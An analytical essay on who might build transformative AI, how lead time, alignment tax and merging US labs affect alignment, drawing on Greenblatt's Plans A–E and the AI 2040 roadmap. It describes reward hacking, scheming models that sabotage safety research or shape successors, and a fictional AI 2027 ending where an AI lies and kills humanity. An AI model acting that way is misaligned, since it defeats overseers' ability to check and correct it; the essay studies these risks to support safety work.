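# Timelines for transformative AI, who builds it, and how hard alignment becomes

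## Who could build transformative AI, and what makes alignment hard in practice

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, and it is unclear who will. It could come from several competing companies, one or two companies that have pulled ahead, a government-led project or an international project. Whoever builds it will face the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when they cannot check its work. Part of that problem is the same for every developer, but the rest depends on the developer's circumstances, such as how much time it has, how close its rivals are and how well it guards its systems against theft. Since nobody has aligned a transformative system, most numbers in this debate are expert judgements or the output of simple models.

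### What counts as transformative, and what counts as aligned

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that sets off a change in society at least as large as the one that farming or industrialisation brought. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more concrete test, which a system can pass in any of three ways. It could do, without human help, all the scientific work needed to develop some other technology that drives such a change. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the change itself.

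Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system can qualify while lacking many human abilities. The term is therefore broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and much broader than superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain. The definition is also loose, and Muehlhauser later conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. Forecasters mostly ask about something narrower and easier to judge, so a probability for AGI does not apply to transformative AI without further argument. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* also distinguishes the date when someone develops such a system from the date when it changes society, which could be months or years later.

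The shortest definition of alignment in common use comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he meant the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Suppose a company trains an agent to shop online, and a script grades each attempt by looking for an order confirmation. The agent discovers a way to bring up the confirmation page without buying anything. Training rewards this, so the agent does it more, and its score becomes perfect even though it buys nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The future of AI*, a set of fictional scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), depicts AI companies struggling with it across many kinds of task. An agent that orders the wrong size because the customer's request was ambiguous has also failed, but through a lack of competence, since it was trying to do what the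 customer wanted.

Misaligned AI is more worrying when it does work that people cannot easily inspect, such as research into how to align its successor, than when its failures are easy to notice, such as missing parcels. The most extreme outcome is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

### Two senses of difficulty

People who disagree about how hard alignment is are often talking about different things. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that nature fixes. It includes which ways of training produce scheming (a system hiding its real aims from its developers) and how much performance a developer loses by keeping a system's reasoning readable to humans. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that a civilisation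 could face without losing control. Carlsmith combines the two in words, and the same idea as a formula is:

P(control kept) = Σ P(problem profile) × P(control kept, given that profile)

The sum covers every problem profile that could be the real one. The second factor depends on who the developer is, but the first does not, because the same training method on the same data gives the same result in a ministry as in a start-up.

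Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance alignment is easy, a 40% chance it is moderately hard and a 30% chance it is very hard. A patient developer succeeds with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three cases, or 65% overall. A rushed developer succeeds with probability 1, 0.3 and 0, or 42% overall. The moderately hard case accounts for 20 of the 23 percentage points between them, so someone confident that alignment is easy or close to hopeless has little reason on these grounds to care who builds the system.

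Carlsmith writes about a whole civilisation, but the same distinction applies to a single developer. Practical alignment difficulty is how hard it is for a particular developer to align its systems, given its time, staff, information and incentives. It also depends on feedback, since a developer learns from failures in weaker systems only if somebody notices and reports them, and on whether the developer adopts known methods that work. The two senses of difficulty overlap a bit. Whether a training method produces scheming is a fact of nature, but the developer picks the method and may pick a worse one when in a hurry.

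Carlsmith also offers a simple model in which a developer must keep its capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, within its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. Developers can widen the safety range through safety research, find its limit through risk evaluation, and stay within it through restraint. The task is harder with several developers, since one may be careful while another isn't, and each may take more risk for fear of what the others would do with a lead. They can also help each other by sharing research, evaluation methods and norms.

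### The development models

A development model describes how many projects are building the most advanced AI, who controls them and how open they are. The table scores five development models. The scores classify each model in its usual form, and actual cases will vary.

| Development model | Number of projects at the frontier | Who controls them | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing companies | High | Company managements, subject to ordinary regulation | Medium: the public can buy access, while the weights and the best methods stay private |
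| A few leading companies | Low, perhaps one to three | Company managements, often with close government ties | Low to medium: the strongest systems may stay inside the company |
| Government-led project | Usually one per country | A government, which decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model | Low: secrecy rules apply |
| International project | One, or one dominant project | A body that answers to its member states | Mixed: members can look inside, others perhaps not |
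| Wide diffusion through open-weight models | High for running and adapting models, lower for training them | Whoever has a copy | High |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A government-led project in the United States could take several forms, some of which would leave much of the work to companies.

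Scenario exercises often combine the three dimensions into one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, uses a single axis, "Distribution and model access". At one end, a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, closed models far outperform open ones and access is expensive. At the other end, many compete, open models are about as good and everyone can afford them. CFG uses a simpler axis, from one dominant actor to several competing ones. Both are sensible ways to limit the number of scenarios, but they leave out combinations that matter for alignment.

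One such combination is a private company working in secret. In CFG's fast scenario, a fictional firm called FrontierAI releases an open-weight agent to great excitement, but most people do not know that the model is already five months out of date. The firm keeps its best system internal, and that system is beyond what most government departments have seen. Frontier AI is therefore closed and under private control, even though an observer who counted downloads would conclude that it was spreading widely.

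Several projects could also operate under one supervisor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. The projects would still compete, but a single authority could stop any of them. The note also describes the reverse, in which a single project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with many companies, which adapt and sell them.

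Forethought distinguishes government involvement from centralisation, which is a fall in the number of independent projects at the frontier, whether caused by the market or by a government decision. A government can be deeply involved through defence contracts or public-private partnerships without reducing the number of projects, and a market can shrink to one company without any government plan.

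Two rows of the table can also be true at once. The Government Office for Science expects frontier AI development to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while many less advanced capabilities become cheap and widely available. AI development may therefore be centralised for the newest systems but not for systems a year older.

### Alignment tax and lead time

Two quantities link the development models to alignment. The first is the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats these as three separate taxes.

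A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing power needed at run time to recover that ability. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He puts the tax at 40% when the model produces four answers on a tenth of tasks, but by his own definition it is 30%. A development tax is the additional spending on staff, computing and human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The third tax is delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once the tools existed. He warns against extrapolating that improvement, because the same techniques stop working when models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate.

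The alignment tax can be negative. On average, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a model trained to be helpful is easier to use.

More recent research looks at reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the model's reasoning performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if nothing was lost. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects several findings of such losses, and one finding that safety training on shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that the loss depends on how developers train and test models, and should not be assumed unavoidable. That seems right, but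 much of this work is about getting models to handle malicious requests safely. It provides little evidence about how much performance would be lost in aligning a system whose work its developers cannot check. That is the loss that matters for takeover, and nobody has measured it.

Even a small alignment tax affects adoption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces general capability. Its own method, which adds synthetic text to the existing training data, is meant to do both. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He worries much less about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise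 the cost to only 11%.

The second quantity is lead time, which is how long the leading developer could stand still before a competitor caught up. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and aligning the next system properly would delay A by four months. If B skips the work, A finishes with two months in hand. If A had started only two months ahead, the same care would leave it two months behind. In general:

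new lead = old lead − (A's delay − B's delay)

When both companies accept the four-month delay, A's lead stays at six months. The lead shrinks by the difference between their delays, so a rule that binds everyone can let A be cautious without losing its lead. If every generation of models needs a four-month delay and B never delays, a six-month lead covers one generation and runs out during the second. Theft can end the lead sooner, since a competitor that steals A's weights catches up at once.

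The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of planning notes for a safety-minded leading company, assumes the company is 1–12 months ahead of its competitors and has it use most of that lead to pause for safety work. The company has to keep some of the lead for the period after handoff, the point at which a developer lets AI systems run further AI development and safety work with little human checking. If using the resulting safety solution puts developers at little disadvantage, the leader can give it to competitors and expect them to use it. If the disadvantage remains large, competitors who are racing hard will reject the solution, and the leader will have to try to outrun or stop them.

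A development model affects how hard alignment is in practice in several ways. It influences how long the leader's lead is and whether anyone is willing to use that lead for alignment work. It also determines whether computing power and safety staff are concentrated in one place, and how far a developer falls behind competitors by accepting the alignment tax. Each additional developer at the frontier might get alignment wrong, but might also find a method the rest can copy. Security determines whether a lead survives theft, and openness determines who outside the project can spot a mistake. Some arrangements also make it easier to agree on a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it. A single change can affect several of these factors at once, making alignment easier in some ways and harder in others. For example, Forethought points out that merging Western projects would end the race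 between them, but would also remove the competitors with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice.

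## How much time the leading developer has for alignment work

A company with a three-month lead can stop making its AI more capable for three months before a competitor catches up. If it pauses now, its safety researchers get three months of work at their usual pace, on models that are probably too weak to take over. If it waits until AI can do much of the safety research, a pause of the same length could produce a year's worth of work or more, on systems much closer to the dangerous ones. The company can't do both, because the first pause would use up its lead.

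### What a month of lead time buys

Many of the numbers in this debate come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries agree to slow AI development. The roadmap describes AI's usefulness as a speed-up of research labour. A threefold speed-up means that AI helps as much as if every researcher at the company worked three times as fast. The authors expect AI to speed up safety research less than AI research as a whole, and one of their estimates uses this rule:

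safety research speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

The table applies the rule to a three-month pause.

| AI research speed-up | Safety research speed-up | Ordinary safety work done in a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None (1x) | 1x | 3 months |
| 3x | 1.9x | 6 months |
| 15x | 5.1x | 15 months |
| 100x | 15.8x | 48 months |

The exponent is a guess, and the results are sensitive to it. With 0.4 instead of 0.6, a pause at the 15x level would yield about 9 months of work rather than 15. According to the roadmap, safety research is also likely to fall further behind once the AI research speed-up passes 15x, so the last row is probably too generous.

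The exponent is below one because safety research is harder to check. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as getting a program to run. But even experts often disagree about whether a conceptual argument about alignment is right. However, safety research depends more on labour and less on computing power than AI research in general does, so extra labour should produce more progress in it.

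People also need time to understand what the AI has done, however fast it works. Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs*, expect people to need at least a few months to work out how to hand over to AI safely, so they see little benefit in AI that works 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times. Suppose a safety project needs three months of human checking, plus work that would take people ten months but that AI can do instead. The project takes three and a half months at 20x and just over three at 500x, so a company with a two-month lead can't finish in time at either speed.

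Developers could build many of the tests early, as a reader who commented on the essay suggested. For example, they could prepare careful datasets for evaluating the models that score an AI's answers during training. This would take money and staff time but wouldn't reduce the leading developer's lead, since the company would go on developing AI in the meantime. However, the tests are hard to build early because they have to suit models that don't exist yet.

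### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what safety work could look like at different levels of political will, meaning how much governments and company leaders would give up to avoid AI takeover. Each level leaves a different amount of time for that work. The paper also includes a Plan E, which mostly describes what happens when almost nobody is trying to prevent takeover.

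| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | The government secures a lead, and developers use it for a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | The company spends its own lead on misalignment, then makes a fast and possibly makeshift handoff |
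| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | The team uses a little computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Those who are worried try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The overall risk is the average risk across the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan's conditions are. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, although there seems to be a strong argument for working on political will, since by his figures moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points.

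The two views are compatible, because preparing for a plan is different from making its conditions more likely. The value of preparing is the chance that the conditions arise multiplied by how much the preparation would then reduce risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that good preparation cuts the risk under a plan by 10 percentage points. It lowers overall risk by 4 points if the plan's conditions have a 40% chance of arising, but by only half a point if they have a 5% chance. Plan A also leaves little risk to remove, and under Plan E hardly anyone would use the preparation. Plans C and D both depend on the employees and leaders of AI companies, so Greenblatt gives these people a central role.

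The 7% and 75% figures are one researcher's judgements about events with no precedent, so there is no track record to check them against. I trust the figures much less than the claim that more will and more time reduce risk.

It is also tempting to treat the drop from 75% to 7% as the effect of an extra ten years. But the plans bundle lead time with political will, and the figures can't separate the two. Between Plan E and Plan A the developers gain time, but they also gain managers who want to use it, governments that restrain competitors, and a much larger safety budget. A rough way to see the problem is:

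time spent on alignment = lead time × share of the lead that the developer is willing to spend

A company with a 12-month lead that spends a tenth of it on alignment gets 1.2 months of alignment work, while a company with a 3-month lead that spends four-fifths of it gets 2.4 months. The formula leaves out how well a developer uses the time, which probably also improves with political will.

Another problem with treating these risks as the effect of choosing a plan is that the risk under a plan partly reflects the kind of world in which people would adopt it. If countries cooperated because they had caught AI systems scheming, Plan A would tend to be adopted when alignment was unusually hard. But they might also cooperate because AI was advancing slowly, and then Plan A would tend to be adopted when alignment was easier. A better test would hold political will fixed and change only the lead,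 for example by asking several forecasters for the risk under Plan C with a two-month lead and then with a nine-month lead.

### A roadmap for a company with a few months' lead

The AI 2040 roadmap covers Plan C in much more detail. It assumes a company that is 1–12 months ahead, whose managers would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards going ahead. Conditions are far easier under Plan A in *AI 2040* itself, where many people would have years to work with AI of roughly human ability. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and offer it as advice rather than a forecast. They expect real companies to behave much less sensibly.

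The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI speeds up AI research labour more than threefold, or can do nearly all of what a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Before then, AI poses little direct threat of takeover, but it also can't transform safety research. The company can use this phase to develop the methods and tests it will need later.

During the second phase, mitigation, AI becomes capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger, and also very useful for safety research. The company keeps developing more capable AI, which preserves its lead, and puts a great deal of AI labour into safety. For example, AI can help researchers build deliberately misaligned models and use them to test whether their methods would detect or prevent scheming. It can also help lengthen the lead by improving the technology for verifying an international agreement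 or by showing governments what the latest systems can do.

According to the roadmap, the greatest risk at this stage is that a misaligned AI will tamper with its successors so that they share its aims, followed by the risk that it will sabotage safety research. If nobody notices the sabotage, the company will begin its pause believing that it is closer to a solution than it is. An AI that isn't scheming can also waste the company's time by producing plausible but poor work in areas where people struggle to judge quality. An *AI 2040* co-author has since conceded that making AI good enough at philosophical work may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

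#### The pause

In the third phase, the company stops increasing its AI's general capability and uses up most of its lead. By default, this pause begins when the AI would be capable enough to take over both AI development and the accompanying safety work if developers could align it and fix any narrow weaknesses. The roadmap calls this level Min-H, short for minimum handoff. It is a threshold of ability only, so a scheming model could reach it.

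The roadmap argues only loosely for stopping at this point. Roughly, if the company stopped earlier, each month of the pause would yield less safety research, and that research would be on weaker models. If it stopped later, it would face a greater danger of scheming and gain only abilities it doesn't need, since AI at Min-H can already do the safety work. This assumes the company can reach Min-H without losing control first. The authors accept some risk of losing control in return for more time at the stage where they think time is most valuable.

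Larsen's 80% range for the AI research speed-up at Min-H is 5x to 100x, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that range. Under the 0.6 rule, a one-month pause would be worth 2.6 months of ordinary safety research at the low end and about 16 months at the high end. A company at the low end would need a six-month pause to do as much safety research as a company at the high end could do in one month.

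The company might have good reason to choose a different stopping point. With an unusually long lead, it could pause earlier as well as at Min-H. It might also go beyond Min-H if the AI's limited ability were holding the research back. The authors doubt it will be, because they expect human understanding to be the limit, and a smarter AI would only have to wait longer for people to catch up. In Plan D there may be no choice of stopping point, since a small safety team can't make the company stop.

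Researchers spend much of the pause finding out whether they can trust the company's tests. A scheming model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, so they have to deal with scheming before they can trust good results. They also need tests of the work the AI will do after handoff, including strategy and conceptual research that people can't easily check. They then train the AI on some of these tests and hold others back, to see whether it also improves on tasks it hasn't practised.

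Each round takes time, so even if the methods work, the plan could fail because the company can't repeat them often enough. Greenblatt and Stastny think this kind of testing will be hard in any case, and will probably be a mess if a company has to do it all in a few months.

The roadmap weighs each additional week of pause against the chance that a competitor will overtake the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing another month would lower the chance of a disastrous handoff by 5 percentage points but raise the chance that a reckless competitor overtakes the company and causes a disaster by 3 points. The company should wait. If the second figure were 8 points, it should hand off now, even if the handoff were still dangerous. A company could easily see signs of scheming, which are a reason for a longer pause, at the same time as signs that a competitor is catching up, which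 are a reason for a shorter one.

The company must still save part of its lead for the period after handoff. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that a well-prepared AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. They put a question mark after the 90%. If one month is enough, a company with a six-month lead can pause for five months, and a company with a two-month lead can pause for only one. If people need three months to check the work, the company with the two-month lead will have to hand over to an AI it hasn't properly checked.

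#### The handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny recommend that the company hand over strategic decisions as well as research to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. They expect less capable AI to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. It would also do less harm if somebody stole or misused it. If more capable AI turns out to be necessary, the first AI can spend a long time, relative to how fast it works, deciding whether to build it.

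The first AI doesn't have to be perfectly aligned if it is aligned and competent enough to make the next one better, which then improves the one after that. This would greatly reduce what the company has to achieve during the pause, but it may not work. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this is possible, though they say nobody knows exactly how it would work or how good the first AI must be. An AI that falls just short of the standard could make its successors steadily worse, and by then people would have stopped checking closely.

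A second difficulty affects when to pause. AI capable enough to take over safety research might already be far more capable than people in other respects, or might become so within a month. This would be especially likely if safety research required AI to learn from as few examples as a top human expert does, because such an AI could also learn from vastly more data than any person and might soon surpass people in most fields. Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect safe handoff to need this kind of learning, but they aren't confident, and they have no particular solution if it does. In that case, a company that waited for Min-H before pausing would pause too late.

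Companies may never deliberately hand their research over to AI. Greenblatt and Larsen expect them to increase capability too quickly while insisting for too long that people stay in charge. Eventually events would move too fast for people to follow, and AI would be running the research without anyone having decided that it should. A company could make this mistake while believing it was being careful, because building stronger AI under human supervision feels safer than handing over to weaker AI.

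A company that can't make handoff safe in time has few other options. It could stop competing, let competitors overtake it, and put all its staff and computing power into safety research for whoever finishes first. The roadmap says this might look right in hindsight, but that chief executives would almost certainly refuse. The company could also use AI to develop emulations of human brains, which could do the work at computer speed. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, so it is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

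According to the roadmap, AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. The roadmap is meant to make the best use of too little time, which sometimes means accepting risks that the company would reject if competitors were further behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published *AI 2040*, argues for far more time. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with him, Plan A would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development to allow time to solve alignment. The longest lead that the roadmap considers is about a tenth of that.

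### How large the leads are now

Benchmark results can help estimate whether a company is likely to have even a few months for alignment work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many of these results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress, so a gap in scores can be roughly converted into a gap in time.

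First place on the index changes quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

The leading company's lead, meaning the time its competitors would need to match it, could be shorter or longer than seven weeks, because a model's time in first place depends on when companies release their models. Suppose two companies are level and improve at the same rate, but one releases models in January and July and the other in April and October. Each model will spend three months in first place although neither company is ahead. Now suppose a company is a year ahead of everyone else and releases a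 better model every seven weeks. Each of its models will spend only seven weeks in first place before the company's next model replaces it.

In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead among reasoning models on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. Companies take much longer than 16 days to build a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been well advanced with o3 when Google took first place. Google's true lead may have been zero or negative. A public ranking can also understate a company's lead if the company has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

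The scores are also too imprecise to reliably distinguish a one-month lead from a three-month lead, though they can show that one developer is a year ahead of another. In the same data, o3 scored 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, a difference of about two months of progress. But the 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, a range equivalent to four months of progress, and overlaps with the interval for o3. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift slightly as new results come in, and that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

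The gap between the United States and China is easier to measure because it is larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data include models from December 2025, but the gap may have changed since. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap is also a rough, indirect estimate of how far freely downloadable models trail the frontier. If developers who are behind tune their models to benchmarks more than the leaders do, the real gap is larger than measured.

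The relevant gap depends on who else slows down. If one company pauses alone, the next American company may be only weeks behind. If a rule made all American developers pause together, the nearest competitor would probably be Chinese, and the available time would be closer to seven months. That would put every American developer within the range of Plan C, but Plan B needs one to three years, and even the largest gap Epoch AI measured only just reaches that range. Plan B would therefore require the US government to lengthen the lead as well as protect it.

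All these measurements come from a period before AI could run AI research by itself, and it is hard to say how well they will apply once it can. A competitor that follows exactly the same path as the leader, seven months later, will stay seven months behind even if progress becomes ten times faster, although the difference in ability will grow. The competitor can catch up sooner if it uses the leader's released models to speed up its own research. A company that keeps its best models to itself in the months before a pause could therefore begin the pause with a longer lead than any public index shows.

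## What changes when compute and staff are pooled in one project

A government that wanted its country's leading developer to have more time could merge the frontier AI companies into one project. Each company now trains models on its own share of the chips and keeps its best methods to itself, so several teams may be solving the same problem separately. A merged project could give one team most of the country's AI computing power, or compute, and give all the companies' safety researchers access to the strongest models.

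### How a merger could lengthen the lead

More compute should speed up the project's progress and so lengthen its lead over its nearest rival. The project could then use the longer lead to pause when AI becomes dangerous. Forethought calls this somewhat paradoxical, because the project speeds up now to slow down later. A merger also changes who the nearest rival is, because once the project includes all the leading American companies, its closest competitor is probably in China.

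Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A merger then brings the American project's next models forward by six months, while China's pace stays the same. The lead grows to 15 months. On Greenblatt's scale, that moves the United States from the top of the range for Plan C into the range for Plan B, which needs a lead of one to three years. The project could pause for a year and still have three months of lead left for the period after handoff.

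China might respond by merging its own developers. In general:

new lead = old lead + months the US gains − months China gains

If China gains four months, the American lead is 11 months rather than 15. If bureaucracy also erases three of the six months the American project gained, the lead falls to eight months, which is shorter than before the merger.

China's gain from pooling would depend on how much of its compute was still spread among separate companies. In *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's fictional month-by-month account of AI taking over AI research, China merges its developers first. They start sharing ideas in 2026 and are sharing model weights by the end of that year. When the United States merges its companies in late 2027, almost all of China's AI compute already belongs to one project, so China has little left to pool.

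### How large a merged project could be

The best-known estimate comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, which Berg and Ho wrote for Epoch AI in 2025. They consider a US government project that takes over private companies' AI compute and spends about as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They conclude that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations (basic calculations), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about 500 times as many as the largest training run known at the time.

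One of their two calculations starts from money:

training compute = spending on chips × chip speed per dollar × length of the run × share of top speed achieved

The Apollo programme's peak share of the economy would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume that the project spends that much each year for three years, that four-fifths of the money goes on chips, and that chip speed per dollar improves by 30% a year. A 100-day run at 40% of the chips' top speed would then perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. In a second calculation, they extrapolate Nvidia's sales and assume that the project gets nearly all the AI chips in the United States, equivalent to 27 million H100s. This yields about 3 × 10^29 operations.

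Running those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find the power, since companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and emergency laws could put the project first in the queue. They assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before they attempt one this large.

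The whole effort would put the project about two years ahead of the normal growth in training compute, but only about one of those years would come from merging the companies. The merger would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. This gain would happen only once. AI Futures Project estimates that about half of past AI progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms. If so, a year's growth in compute is worth roughly six months of overall progress, which is the gain in the example above.

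The sums look less extraordinary than they did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on compute this year, about a fifth of that budget. The comparison is loose, because the trillion dollars pays for data centres that will serve many kinds of customers for years. Still, the industry can evidently raise such sums without a national project, so a government could contribute mainly by putting the compute under one management.

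Berg and Ho's chip count now looks low as well. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, triple the total a year earlier.

Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, all American, probably had less than half between them. Merging all five would therefore give the project at most about three to five times as much compute as OpenAI had, which fits Berg and Ho's estimate.

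The benefit of pooling will shrink if the leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's compute. If one company already had 40% and a merger raised this to 50%, the merged project would have only a quarter more compute than the company had alone. An early merger would gain more, but it would give China longer to respond before the United States needed the extra lead.

### What could cancel the gain

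Extra compute helps only if the project uses it well. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and thinks having fewer projects could reduce innovation. One reader of the note argued that merging the companies now would be more likely to slow AI down than speed it up. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run first and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one.

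When companies compete, the best-run one also sets the pace. Suppose that, with the same compute, a developer's speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average. The fastest of five such developers would run at about 1.33 on average, and a single project at 1. The merged project would need its extra compute to make it a third faster just to match the fastest of the five. This calculation overstates the merged project's disadvantage if the government builds it around the leading company, as it probably would. But if that company later became badly run, no domestic competitor could overtake it.

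The same reader pointed out that the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to build the technology and investors willing to pay for it, and nobody yet knows exactly how the first system with human-level general ability will work. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that merging might slow progress, but could imagine changing their mind if a merger brought in far more compute.

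A slower project might still be good for alignment, because safety researchers would have more time before transformative AI arrives. However, bureaucracy would presumably slow the safety researchers too. China could also use the delay to catch up, which would leave less time for a pause at the stage when a pause is most useful.

China may merge its own companies. According to Forethought, it might also try harder to steal the American project's weights, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project down. China might centralise more quickly and efficiently than the United States, which could shrink the American lead.

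The longer lead may also be harder to spend on alignment. If a government takes over the country's AI companies to beat China, it will struggle to explain to voters why the project should then pause for six months. Suppose a company with a nine-month lead would have spent a third of it, or three months, on alignment. If the merged project has a 15-month lead but its political leaders allow it to spend only a tenth of that on alignment, it will have a month and a half, half as much time as the company would have spent.

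### What happens to the safety researchers

A merger could help alignment even if it didn't extend the project's lead over its rivals. Safety researchers at competing companies can't freely share unpublished results, and many of them have no access to the strongest model because another company owns it. In one project, they could work on the same system and check one another's conclusions.

Researchers in a merged project could also all make the same mistake. Experts still disagree about which alignment methods will work, so the project's managers have to choose which ones to rely on. If they put everyone on one approach and it fails, no other team in the country will be trying something different on an equally powerful model. A merged project can avoid this by funding several approaches and letting the teams argue, but its managers have to want that. Separate companies produce some variety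 without anyone planning it, although they often hire from the same small field and copy each other's published methods.

### A merger in a worked scenario

*AI 2027* has two endings, and American companies merge in the more hopeful one. In September 2027 the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI compute and is two months ahead of China's merged project, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

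In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The government uses that successor throughout the armed forces and in policymaking. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. According to AI Futures Project, the secret project previously had about ten people with at least a year's experience in alignment, so the newcomers increase its expertise fivefold. They catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts the model down. The team builds a weaker replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain rebuilds.

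The government merges the companies only after the safety work is under way. It uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Another 20% is in the United States but stays outside the project because it is scattered among small sites, is running critical services or would be too hard to secure.

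Hundreds more alignment researchers then join the project, and by January 2028 it has an aligned and readable model. In February its best model speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's.

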